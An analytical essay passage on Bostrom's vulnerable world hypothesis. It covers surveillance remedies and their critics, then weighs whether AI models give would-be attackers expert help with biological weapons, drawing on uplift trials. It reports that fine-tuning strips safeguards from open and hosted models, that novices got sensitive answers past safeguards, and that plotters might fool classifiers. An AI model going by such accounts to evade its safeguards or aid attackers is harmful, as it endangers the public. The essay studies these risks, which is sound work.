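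One safeguard would require several independent parties to approve each use of the surveillance system. This would make abuse less likely, just as needing accomplices makes bombings less likely. If an abuse needed the consent of five officials, and each had an independent 10% chance of giving it, all five would agree on average only once in 100,000 attempts. But a ruler who appointed all five could get their consent every time.

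The safeguards would also have to last. If the people in charge had a 1% chance each year of being replaced by tyrants, the chance of tyranny within a century would be 63%. Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might make totalitarianism less likely by preventing a more dangerous project begun in a crisis. He also acknowledges in a note that even a system that worked as intended might inspire other countries to build their own without democratic safeguards.

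Whether to build the surveillance system early depends on numbers that Bostrom does not estimate. Suppose the system would prevent half of all Type-1 catastrophes, and a lasting world tyranny would be as bad as civilizational devastation. If the chance of a Type-1 catastrophe is 2%, the system removes one percentage point of risk, so it does more harm than good if it adds more than one point to the risk of tyranny. If the chance is 60%, it could add up to 30 points and still be worth building.

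Bostrom claims only a "pro tanto" reason for more surveillance and stronger global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, though some critics write as if he recommended the Panopticon for the world as it is. But he does go beyond neutral analysis when he tells readers who can influence surveillance and governance that fundamental changes may be the only general protection.

### Who would hold the power

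Bostrom barely discusses the downsides of his remedy because, he says, people already know them well. Hanson objects to this in his Overcoming Bias post on the hypothesis. He thinks people should look as hard for unappreciated downsides of governance as Bostrom did for unappreciated benefits. He gives some examples in another post, *Beware Competent World Govt*. He had long feared that a world government might rot, commit "civilizational suicide" or forbid people to colonize the universe. He then realized that he had missed a more worrying possibility, a very competent world government with bad values.

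Bostrom does list several familiar dangers. Despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, people with unpopular beliefs could no longer hide, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Hanson's complaint is still fair, because readers cannot compare a benefit developed over many pages with costs covered in a paragraph.

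The economist Bryan Caplan had already given a reason to fear a world government in Econlib's *What the Future* (2005). He argued that a totalitarian regime can last only if it passes power to people who still believe in it. As long as free countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders see something of the outside world or fall dangerously behind its rivals, and what they see demoralizes them. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals to keep up with. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere.

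If Caplan is right, surveillance and global governance, the two parts of Bostrom's remedy, are more dangerous together than apart. Surveillance would protect a bad regime from its own citizens, and global governance would remove the foreign competition that might otherwise weaken it.

Bostrom could reply that his argument calls only for the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle the most dangerous disputes between states. But a camera that can record someone making a bomb can also record a political meeting, so the powers would stay narrow only if the people in control kept them that way. Bostrom also accepts that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, a single superpower could impose the remedy on everybody else, and that the argument does not require fully legitimate means.

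Several scholars of global risk object to this way of reasoning about emergencies. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticize an influential approach to studying existential risk for advocating "dangerous mitigation strategies". They also worry about the "securitisation" of existential risk. In the study of international relations, securitizing an issue means presenting it as a threat to the survival of something valuable, which then seems to justify exceptional measures. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to consider the dangers of such measures and to make their policy recommendations more democratic.

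Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, takes a more favorable view of security. He proposes a policy framework centered on protecting humankind, and he warns that treating threats to humanity as matters of national security could make them worse. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, also presents this framework as an alternative to national security. The warning applies to surveillance because national governments would run most of it. Bostrom himself notes that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on how effectively modern states can tax, conscript and persuade their own people. A government that could watch everyone might therefore be better at both preventing private attacks and fighting wars.

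In *Existential security*, a response to Sears, Hobson and Corry (2023) doubt that anyone can simply transfer security from nations to humanity. They describe Bostrom's hypothesis as "the most dramatic indication to date" of where an uncritical embrace of security thinking may lead. They argue that a threat is direct and looming, while a risk is only a condition that makes future harm possible. If governments treat every risk as a threat, the emergency has no natural end, because something could always go wrong. They also fear that a "global security elite" would speak for humanity, and that its measures would extend the existing hierarchy of powerful and weak states.

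Hobson and Corry also warn that talk of a single humanity hides how unequally people are exposed to danger. Liedo and Rueda (2021), in *In Defense of Posthuman Vulnerability*, distinguish the vulnerability everyone shares by being human from the much greater exposure to harm that some people face because of their social circumstances. Their subject is human enhancement, and they mention Bostrom's paper only in a footnote, but the distinction is useful here. Surveillance could reduce the shared danger of a black ball while making life more dangerous for minorities and dissidents, whom officials already tend to suspect.

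These critics do not explain how a world with easy nukes could survive without drastic policing, and Bostrom could fairly say that ordinary politics would not survive there either. Ćirković defends Bostrom against Hobson and Corry, arguing that Bostrom's measures would increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the threat. That is a good defense if people know how large the threat is. But if they have to act before they know, as Bostrom's timing argument suggests, whoever estimates the threat also decides how much power the authorities get.

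### Dangers that policing does not reach

Bostrom says that surveillance and global governance together would stabilize most vulnerabilities. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim describes one that surveillance would not help with. He suggests that civilization could collapse without any black ball, because ordinary useful technologies come to depend on one another. If a system needs all of its parts, its chance of failing grows with their number. With 100 parts that each have an independent 1% chance of failing, that chance is 63%.

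Failures in the real world are often linked, too. Manheim gives the example of carmakers that had tried to protect their supply chains. When the 2011 tsunami in Japan shut down a pigment factory, they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought from it. He argues that restricting technology and strengthening global governance would plausibly reduce this kind of danger, but that preventive policing would not, because such failures can happen without anyone intending harm.

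Manheim does not discuss the Panopticon, but it would be the kind of system he worries about. It would need electricity, networks and software to work everywhere at once, and a shared fault could disable it across whole continents. With Bostrom's "very easy nukes", someone could build a bomb during an outage of a single afternoon. A society that relied on surveillance and had let other protections lapse could be in more danger during such an outage than one that had never built the system.

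### The Ye Wenjie effect

The calculations above treat the apocalyptic residual as a fixed number of people. Ćirković argues that totalitarianism produces a significant part of the residual. If he is right, surveillance could create some of the attackers it is supposed to catch.

He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye, a young astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. The authorities brand her a traitor and force her to join a labor brigade. Later, at a secret military radio base, she receives a message from an alien world urging humans to stay silent. By then she despises humanity, so she answers and invites the aliens to invade. She later murders her husband and others to keep the message secret.

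Ćirković thinks totalitarianism can lead people to this point in two ways. Some embrace its ideology and come to revel in destruction, as in the Spanish Falangist motto he cites, "Long live death!" Others, like Ye, suffer under it and lose all sympathy for humankind. He fears a vicious circle in which governments gradually expand surveillance to stop attackers, the surveillance becomes oppressive, and the oppression radicalizes more people, which seems to justify more surveillance.

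His main illustration is a novel, which is weak evidence for a claim about real people. He defends using fiction by noting that H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about nuclear war helped inspire Szilard. This shows that a novel can suggest an idea worth investigating, but not that repression turns many people against humanity. A victim of tyranny seems more likely to hate the tyrants. Even in Liu's novel, Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire won over by radical environmentalism. Ćirković also cites scholarship on the morbid side of totalitarian movements, but he does not estimate how much of the residual such movements produce.

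If the police stopped 99% of attackers, surveillance would reduce the number of successful attacks unless it also made the residual a hundred times larger. If they stopped only half, doubling the residual would cancel the benefit. Ćirković's argument is therefore most persuasive for the years when governments are still expanding surveillance, which is already oppressive but not yet very effective. It might also apply to Bostrom's standby system, which could alienate people for decades before it stopped an attack.

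### Fewer attackers or better policing

Ćirković proposes to shrink the residual directly. He wants governments to resist totalitarian movements and to help those already radicalized to abandon their views. He suspects that people who turned against the world because they opposed a totalitarian government may be easier to reach, since their opposition probably began with sound moral feelings. He offers these measures to supplement Bostrom's policies, and calls for more research on how to carry them out.

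Bostrom expects such efforts to achieve little, as his estimate for halving the residual shows. He is right about easy nukes if thousands of people are willing to use them, and about a disease that could end civilization in one release if dozens of people would try to release it every year.

Ćirković has the better argument when only a few people can use a weapon. If the expected number of attacks is well below one a year, making those people half as likely to attack nearly halves the annual risk. Bostrom himself favors screening them at that stage.

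Ćirković's case is also stronger for weapons that take a team to make. He expects that even many Type-1 weapons would require a minimum number of people working together. Suppose that making a weapon takes five willing people who already work in the same laboratory. If willingness were spread at random, halving the share of willing people would make it 32 times less likely that all five were willing (½⁵ = 1/32). The real gain would be smaller, since extremists seek one another out. But it could still be much larger than Bostrom's 5% or 10%, and it would apply to Bostrom's own "moderately easy bio-doom", which takes a team of five.

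Deradicalization also has a false-alarm problem if it means finding and treating particular people. Sending a counselor to a thousand innocent people for every dangerous one would do much less harm than imprisoning them, though it might still insult and alienate some. Preventing repression avoids the problem because it doesn't require knowing in advance who would otherwise become an attacker.

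## The case that AI puts mass destruction within many people's reach

People who want to cause mass destruction also need the means to do it, and several writers now expect AI to give those means to many more people. Bostrom did not make this argument in his 2019 paper.

### Where Bostrom placed AI

Bostrom's main real-world candidate for a Type-1 vulnerability is biotechnology, and his abstract opens with do-it-yourself biology tools that might let anyone with basic training kill millions. He mostly treats AI as a Type-2a danger, which comes from the incentives of states and large developers. He lists AI with swarms of killer drones and advances in biological weapons as technologies that might one day give states strong reasons to use them destructively. In a note, he imagines a race to build machine superintelligence in which the leading developer must either launch its system before it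 is safe or lose its lead to someone who will take greater risks. The High-tech Panopticon, part of his remedy, would also use AI to interpret the video from everyone's tag.

Bostrom has since mentioned a more direct danger, the misuse of AI to create weapons of mass destruction. When asked in Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026) whether humanity already lives in a vulnerable world, he answered that AI and biotechnology were still "at least a little bit off" from that stage. He then listed this misuse among the risks people will have to manage. He gave no probability and did not say whom he expected to misuse AI, so the remark could cover states as well as lone attackers.

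A language model cannot destroy a city by itself, which makes it an unusual candidate for a Type-1 technology. But it could help unskilled people make a weapon that only experts can make now, or discover an easy-to-make weapon that nobody has thought of.

### A disturbed loner with an expert's ability

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is mainly worried about unskilled people getting expert help. He explains why in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He takes the title of his section on the subject, "a surprising and terrible empowerment", from Joy's essay, but he rejects Joy's proposal to give up whole areas of technology.

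Amodei observes that killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably can't release a plague. Someone who could release one is probably a molecular biologist with a doctorate, a disciplined personality and a promising career, and so has a lot to lose. Amodei therefore suspects that the ability to cause a catastrophe and the desire to cause one are negatively correlated.

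There are exceptions, such as Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefense researcher who seems to have carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. But none of the attacks that Amodei discusses used a contagious disease, and he thinks even these attackers could not have made one.

He fears that AI will remove this protection by giving the loner the ability of a trained virologist. He worries less about a model reciting facts than about it coaching someone through a long process, the way technical support helps a customer who doesn't understand computers. The coaching might last weeks or months, with the model helping whenever something went wrong.

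Amodei defends the idea that able people are less likely to attack against the objection that many terrorists are fairly well educated. He argues that if an attack takes a lot of skill, the people who succeed at it will be skilled, however few skilled people want to try. Terrorists' education is therefore weak evidence of who would attack if skill no longer mattered.

His evidence for a negative correlation between ability and motive is thin. He plausibly describes a scientist's life and names a few famous exceptions, but gives no figures. The argument doesn't depend on that correlation, though, because giving more people the ability to attack would increase the number of attackers even if the two were unrelated.

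### Three factors

The expected number of attackers is the number of people, times the share able to attack, times the share of those able people who are willing.

AI hardly changes the number of people, unless AI systems count as actors, which Amodei treats as a separate danger. It does raise the share of people able to cause mass destruction. If he is right that ability and willingness are negatively correlated, AI also raises the share of able people who are willing, because the newly able will not have gone through the years of training that tend to filter out unstable people.

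The table applies this to a world of eight billion people. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| Situation | People able | Share of them who attack in a year | Attackers per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Only experts are able | 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.01 |
| AI makes 1% of humanity able, and they are as restrained as experts | 80 million | 1 in 10 million | 8 |
| AI makes 1% able, and they are ten times as willing as experts | 80 million | 1 in 1 million | 80 |
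| The same, but only one in 1,000 of the willing sees it through | 80 million | 1 in 1 billion | 0.08 |

If only experts could cause mass destruction, the expected number of attackers would be one per century. Spreading the ability multiplies that number by 800, and the difference in willingness multiplies it by another ten. If AI gave everyone the ability, as in the limiting case that Bostrom's easy-nukes story describes, the share of able people who are willing would equal the share of humanity who are willing.

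Large increases in the number of successful attacks come from people who previously had no chance of success. Amodei reports that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. If that applied only to experts who would have tried anyway, it would at most triple the number of successful attacks. He also wrote that models without safeguards were probably approaching the point where they could guide someone with a science or engineering degree, but no specific training in biology, through the whole process. That would be a much bigger change because it would add millions of people to those capable of an attack.

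The last row of the table reflects what Amodei considers the best objection to his argument, which is that people who could attack might not bother. A disease might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. Months of careful work may also take more patience than most disturbed people have. If only one willing person in a thousand had the patience, the 80 attackers a year would become one every 12 or 13 years, which is still eight times the rate if only experts were able to attack.

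He adds that murderers seem to follow fashions. Serial killers were very common in the 1970s and 1980s and often copied famous predecessors, while mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s, and he knows of no technological change that explains the shift. This makes it hard to predict the share of people willing to attack. Biological attacks may stay rare because nobody has made them famous, but one successful attack could change that, as Bostrom expects for easy nukes.

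Amodei calls such luck "very flimsy protection". He thinks an attack probably wouldn't happen as soon as many people could carry one out, but he sees a serious risk of a major attack over a few years, with casualties "potentially in the millions or more".

Millions of deaths would be a historic catastrophe, but Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation is 1.2 billion. If each attack killed five million people, it would take 240 successful attacks to reach that threshold through deaths alone. That would take three years at 80 successful attacks a year and 3,000 years at 0.08 a year. Amodei's argument can therefore justify strong precautions without showing that AI creates a Type-1 vulnerability.

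To show that, he would need either frequent attacks or a much worse weapon. He discusses one candidate, "mirror life", meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. Existing organisms might be unable to break down mirror organisms, which in the worst case could crowd out all other life. In a 2024 report warning against such research, scientists said that mirror bacteria could plausibly be created within one to a few decades. Amodei thinks an AI far more capable than any available in January 2026 might shorten that time. A single attacker could then be enough, though he stresses that scientists are very uncertain about both the creation of mirror life and its effects.

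### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen worries more about dangers nobody has noticed than about those like mirror life, which scientists noticed before anyone could make it. His *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) already discussed "recipes for ruin", which he defines as simple, easily executed recipes that are nearly ungovernable and could end humanity, or at least do catastrophic damage to the world.

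In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) applies the idea to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that outperforms people at virtually every cognitive task and can also act in the physical world. He asks whether a cheap and easy technology could end humanity or kill more than 90% of it, a possibility he calls the vulnerable world hypothesis. His version is narrower than Bostrom's, which also covers accidents and wars between states.

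Most debate about superintelligence concerns whether it would escape human control. Nielsen thinks this focus is a mistake, because the basic danger is the power that such systems would confer, whoever used it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A deep understanding of nature can be used for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and much of molecular biology, and it also helped lead to nuclear weapons.
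2. A superintelligence would speed up science, so it might quickly find recipes for ruin that people would otherwise have taken centuries to find or never found at all.
3. A well-behaved system might refuse to reveal them, but some armies, companies and idealists will want systems without such limits.
4. They will be able to build them, because the methods that produce a safe system can easily produce a less safe one.
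5. So dangerous capabilities will spread even if the first superintelligence is perfectly aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend.

Nielsen thinks a deeper reason unrestricted systems are easier to build is that understanding reality is a clear and stable goal, while safety limits depend on what a society considers acceptable, which groups disagree about. He also argues that alignment research can bring the danger sooner. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings to make a model's answers more acceptable. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely popular product, whose success helped start a race toward superintelligence.

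The second step depends on such recipes existing. If they do, faster research makes finding one much more likely. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, suggests that superintelligence might discover threats ten or a hundred times faster than people have. Suppose the chance of finding a recipe for ruin is 1% per century at the present pace. It would rise to almost 10% at ten times that pace and to 63% at a hundred times. These figures give the chance of discovery, not of disaster, because faster science would also help people find protection.

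In the same essay, Nielsen says he finds it "very likely" that superintelligence would discover such recipes, though he admits that other people's intuitions differ greatly. He thinks "how vulnerable is the world?" is a better question than whether the hypothesis is true. In 1900 nobody could have threatened human survival, but by 1960 the great powers plausibly could, at enormous expense. In 2026, he writes, bioengineering has plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors at much lower cost. That question suits AI because a model can make the world more vulnerable without creating anything as extreme as easy nukes.

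Readers of *ASI existential risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum raised two objections. The first was that no plausible physical technology could become a recipe for ruin, apart from biotechnology and perhaps nanotechnology. That would shorten Nielsen's list of dangers, but the list would still include biotechnology, which worries Amodei most. The second was that protective technologies and better institutions can only delay disaster, whereas an aligned superintelligence might be good enough at preventing it to be a lasting solution.

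Nielsen replies to the second objection in a postscript added in June 2025. He argues that unless one organization with an aligned superintelligence "rises to totalitarian dominance", others will build their own systems, and their aims will conflict. An aligned system could provide the lasting solution only if it, or the people who controlled it, could stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. In Bostrom's terms, the world would then have left the semi-anarchic default condition. So the objection describes another way to carry out Bostrom's remedy, and it has the same dangers.

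### Advice, materials and skill

In Bostrom's story, people can build a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery. An AI model supplies only advice, which can't replace a scarce material such as plutonium. AI therefore does far less to spread nuclear weapons than easy nukes would, though Nielsen worries that a future technology could remove this barrier.

Materials are a weaker barrier in biology, where Amodei says scientific progress has already made them much easier to get. Companies make DNA to order, and he notes that no US federal rule required them to check whether an order contained part of a dangerous germ. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He supports mandatory screening in addition to safeguards on AI. The study also shows that governments have an obvious way to make biological weapons harder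 to build, whatever AI models can explain. DNA orders would be easier to screen than the world's purchases of glass and batteries.

Advice also can't fully replace practical skill, because many laboratory techniques depend on tacit knowledge. *The Adolescence of Technology* responds to this objection by comparing a model's help to technical support. A University of Virginia commentary on it, *Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology"* (2026), similarly argues that a capable model could coach someone through "the messy parts" instead of just reciting facts.

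Some test results make this reply more credible. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts how OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. On questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. The best models on the test came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. But a novice with a model has only the answers, without an expert's years of laboratory work. Trials in which novices do the laboratory work themselves are better evidence.

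The skill barrier may also weaken as AI learns to do the work. Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" includes the ability to direct experiments and control laboratory equipment through a computer. An attacker with such a system would need less skill of their own, but would still need access to a suitable laboratory.

### Defenders with the same tools

Unlike easy nukes, AI also helps defenders. They could use it to detect outbreaks, design vaccines and, as Kelly expects, catch plotters.

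Amodei replies that attackers have a natural advantage in biology. A disease spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require organizing huge numbers of people very quickly. He thinks the balance is more even in computer security, where defenders might keep up if they invest enough. He also accepts that future technology could help defenders in biology.

Nielsen similarly argues that society often defends itself through coordinated responses, which move only as fast as its institutions. But he offers fire as a hopeful example. People limit the damage from fire through safer buildings, materials and alarms, rather than by building limits into matches. As of 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. That protection took a long time to build, and it works against fires that are mostly accidental and local.

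Whether AI favors attackers therefore depends on the weapon and on how much time defenders have. AI's help for defenders could come too late against some weapons, such as a disease that spreads widely before anyone notices it.

### When the model can refuse

A hosted AI model runs on its developer's computers and can refuse requests, unlike a battery, which works for anyone who buys it. The developer can also watch for suspicious use and cut people off. Bostrom suggested a similar arrangement for biotechnology, in which customers would order DNA from a few closely monitored providers instead of buying machines to make it themselves.

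Amodei reports that since mid-2025 Anthropic has used separate programs called classifiers to detect and block answers related to biological weapons. A user might still trick a model into revealing one dangerous fact, but Amodei's main concern is someone who needs detailed help for weeks or months. Such a person would give the developer many chances to detect the plot. If each of 30 conversations had an independent 10% chance of exposing it, the overall chance of exposure would be about 96%. A plotter who learned to fool the classifiers might fool them every time, so the true figure could be much lower. Even so, someone who consults a hosted model may be easier to catch than someone who reads in a library.

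These safeguards work only if developers keep them. Amodei says the classifiers account for nearly 5% of the cost of running some models, so a competitor could save money by removing them. He sells access to hosted models, so he has an interest in presenting such safeguards as necessary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking regulation that serves its own interests.

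A hosted model is more like plutonium than glass because a gatekeeper can control access to it. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the AI of that time to cars and airplanes and proposes letting the government block models that fail independent safety tests. He warns that biological risks "may soon follow" the cybersecurity risks that had already appeared, and that the most powerful systems might eventually resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials". Governments have kept such materials out of most people's hands for eighty years. If the comparison holds, guarding the models could prevent a Type-1 vulnerability without watching everyone.

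### When anyone can download it

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model on hardware its developer doesn't control, so no one controls who uses it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Open source LLMs may prove Bostrom's vulnerable world*, compares the release of powerful language models to easy nukes.

Releasing a model's weights removes several protections. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) finds that safeguards are easier to remove from open models. If someone discovers a danger later, the developer generally can't reverse the release, and users don't have to adopt any corrected version it publishes. Nielsen recounts that the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group found that a few hundred dollars' worth of additional training made an open model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. The group concluded that releasing more capable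 models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons "no matter how robustly safeguarded" the models were.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies this reasoning to the people Amodei worries about. If a model had expert-level skill in virology, releasing it could let "inexpert rogue actors" engineer catastrophic weapons, and nobody could monitor their use of the model the way a company monitors use of its own service. The paper calls releasing any model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction irresponsible, but it also acknowledges that open models have clear benefits and recommends that developers weigh each release.

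People outside the apocalyptic residual might also release a dangerous model. Bostrom describes a "unilateralist's curse", in which people who share goals judge a risky step differently, and the most optimistic of them takes it, deciding for everyone. If ten developers had such a model, and each had an independent 10% chance of deciding that releasing it would do more good than harm, the chance of at least one release would be about 65%. Open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so the number of developers who could release a model with a given level of capability can grow quickly.

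*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting open models leaves much of the problem in place. Many companies let customers give hosted models additional training, and researchers have used such training to remove the safeguards from both Llama-2, an open model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted one. Hosting alone therefore does not make a model safe. But a hosting company can inspect the training data its customers submit, test the altered model, or stop offering the service, and it can do none of these once people have their own copies.

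*Beyond the Binary* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warns against treating this as evidence of safety. That warning is slightly too strong, because the absence of such misuse is some evidence about the safety of the models released so far. It is much weaker evidence about a future model that could guide a novice through every step.

The objection that AI can refuse fails for open-weight models, but the other differences from easy nukes remain. Someone who downloads a model still has to obtain materials, do the physical work and overcome whatever defenses exist. Nearly everyone would fail to obtain the material for a nuclear weapon. For biological weapons, governments could still require suppliers to screen orders, even without knowing who had downloaded a model. If novices could get around those controls too, governments would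 have to catch individual plotters, the task for which Bostrom imagined the Panopticon.

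## Evidence on how many people are both willing and able

Bostrom and his critics disagree first about how many plotters there would be. Bostrom expects that thousands of people would destroy a city if it were easy. Pinker and Kelly expect hardly anyone to have both the wish and the means to cause mass destruction.

Researchers know much more about ability than about willingness. They can test how far volunteers get on a laboratory task with an AI model, but they can't run a similar experiment to find out who would use a bomb.

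### What people say about destruction

Torres sorts the people who might want to destroy the world by motive. Apocalyptic terrorists believe this world must end before a better one can begin. Some radical environmentalists think the rest of nature would be better off without humanity. Some people care so much about preventing suffering that they might see ending all life as a duty. Torres calls others "idiosyncratic" actors, such as school shooters who wished they could kill everyone. Very different beliefs can lead to the same wish, which supports Bostrom's view that a large enough population will always include an apocalyptic residual. But Torres's typology does not include a count of the people in each type.

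Surveys come closer to a count. The political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux devised a "need for chaos" scale, which measures how far people agree with statements such as "I think society should be burned to the ground". They and several colleagues later studied surveys from Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, and found that some chaos-seekers wanted to tear society down to rebuild it. Others seemed to enjoy destruction for its own sake, and only they are much like the nihilists in Bostrom's story.

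Psychologists who study "dark" traits such as sadism and psychopathy analyzed answers from more than 37,000 people and found that over 16% agreed that they "would like to make some people suffer", even if it meant suffering too. The apocalyptic residual is defined by a similar willingness to harm others despite serious consequences for themselves. If the same share of all humanity agreed, that would be about 1.3 billion people, or 160,000 times as many as Bostrom's one in a million.

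There are not 1.3 billion people trying to destroy cities. People can agree with a statement without acting on it, and by "some people" they could mean an abusive former husband or a dictator. Some also answer in anger, as a joke, or without reading properly. If only one respondent in a thousand ticked the wrong box, a survey would record a thousand false positives per million respondents, which would hide a true figure of one per million. A larger sample would not fix this, and existing samples are also small for finding such a rare group. A random sample of 37,000 people has less than a 4% chance of containing even one member of a group that makes up a millionth of the population.

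These surveys are therefore consistent with Bostrom's figure but can't confirm it. The figure would be correct if just one in 160,000 of the people who agreed with the statement about suffering went on to destroy a city.

Personality traits also affect whether a willing person could carry out an attack. Estimates suggest that at least 2% of the population meets the criteria for psychopathy. Such people tend to be callous, which might make mass murder easier to contemplate. They also tend to be impulsive and to lack long-term goals, which would seriously hinder them in a project that takes months but would hardly matter if anyone could make a bomb in an afternoon.

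### Aum Shinrikyo

People's actions are better evidence than their questionnaire answers. Bostrom's remark that Aum Shinrikyo would likely have used nuclear or biological weapons seems too cautious, because the cult did try to use the weapons it made. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached a coming apocalypse. He had thousands of followers, including trained scientists, and the group reportedly had hundreds of millions of dollars.

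Aum still fell far short of its aims. It never obtained a nuclear weapon, and its biological attacks in the early 1990s killed nobody. Its chemical weapon attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

Pinker and Kelly can point out that Aum had money, scientists and several years to work, and that these were not enough for mass destruction. Bostrom can reply that Aum had the will and mainly lacked skill, which Amodei fears AI will supply. Aum is also a counterexample to Amodei's suspicion that able people rarely want to cause a catastrophe, since some of its members gave up scientific careers to join.

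Japanese courts sentenced 13 members to death for Aum's killings. That is about one in ten million of Japan's population, a tenth of Bostrom's figure. The true share of potential killers could be higher, because other Japanese people might have done the same if Asahara had recruited them. It could also be lower, because many of the 13 would probably never have killed anyone on their own. Bostrom's calculation assumes that people decide independently, but Aum's members did not.

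### Answering questions and writing plans

The most alarming results on ability come from tests that people do at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience eight sets of difficult problems relevant to biosecurity. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use several leading models from mid-2025. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

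The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets that the experts had attempted. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, so many participants were probably not using them as well as they could have. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

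*ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI models on multi-step biology tasks that require software tools, and finds that the leading models match or exceed human experts. In one demonstration, a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then joined pieces of DNA. Such a robot could make up for a novice's lack of manual skill, but the novice would need access to one.

Several AI developers have tested whether their models help people plan an attack. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large study at Amazon. Most participants had a little relevant education, such as a single college biology course. One group planned with a model from the start. Another planned with only a search engine on the first day, then revised the plan with a model on the second. A third never used a model. Experts scored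 the plans without knowing which group had written them.

Some of the plans written with a model contained instructions as good as an expert's. But the researchers confirmed a material improvement over the search engine only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and are very unlikely to kill a billion people. The scenarios also involved attacks meant to cause 100 or more casualties. Even if an attack killed 100 people, reaching Bostrom's threshold through deaths alone would take 12 million such attacks. The results of such tests are therefore important for public safety but provide little evidence about whether AI creates a Type-1 vulnerability.

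Other developers' trials have been smaller. Anthropic tested novices before it released its Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models, and according to Zhang and colleagues, the models gave them notable help in planning to acquire a biological weapon. Partly because of that result, Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. Zhang's team criticizes such trials for having only eight to ten participants. An earlier trial by the RAND Corporation, which Gupta and colleagues summarize, compared plans from 15 teams and found no significant difference between those made with and without the models available in summer 2023.

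The problem of size remains. In November 2026, the AI company Reflection published its *Beam Model Technical Report*, which describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Some used Reflection's new model, Beam, and others used Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Comparing the models is a sensible way to judge what Beam's release would add to an existing danger, but it can't show how much either model helps beyond a search engine. The participants did no laboratory work, so, as Reflection acknowledges, the trial did not measure practical skill, access to materials, or whether the plans would work.

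### Doing the work in a laboratory

The best evidence on practical skill comes from a randomized trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience. Half had access to the internet alone, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week. Their five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they worked with a harmless virus.

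The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed that 40.4% would succeed with AI and 18.8% without. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. They all overestimated how many novices would succeed and how much the models would help them.

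The trial had too few successes to show whether the models helped. Its results were consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers would have needed roughly 400 people in each group to be reasonably sure of detecting a doubling from 6% to 12%.

The AI group showed some signs of a modest benefit. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they devised after seeing the results, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74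 to 2.62, so it's still possible that AI gave no benefit.

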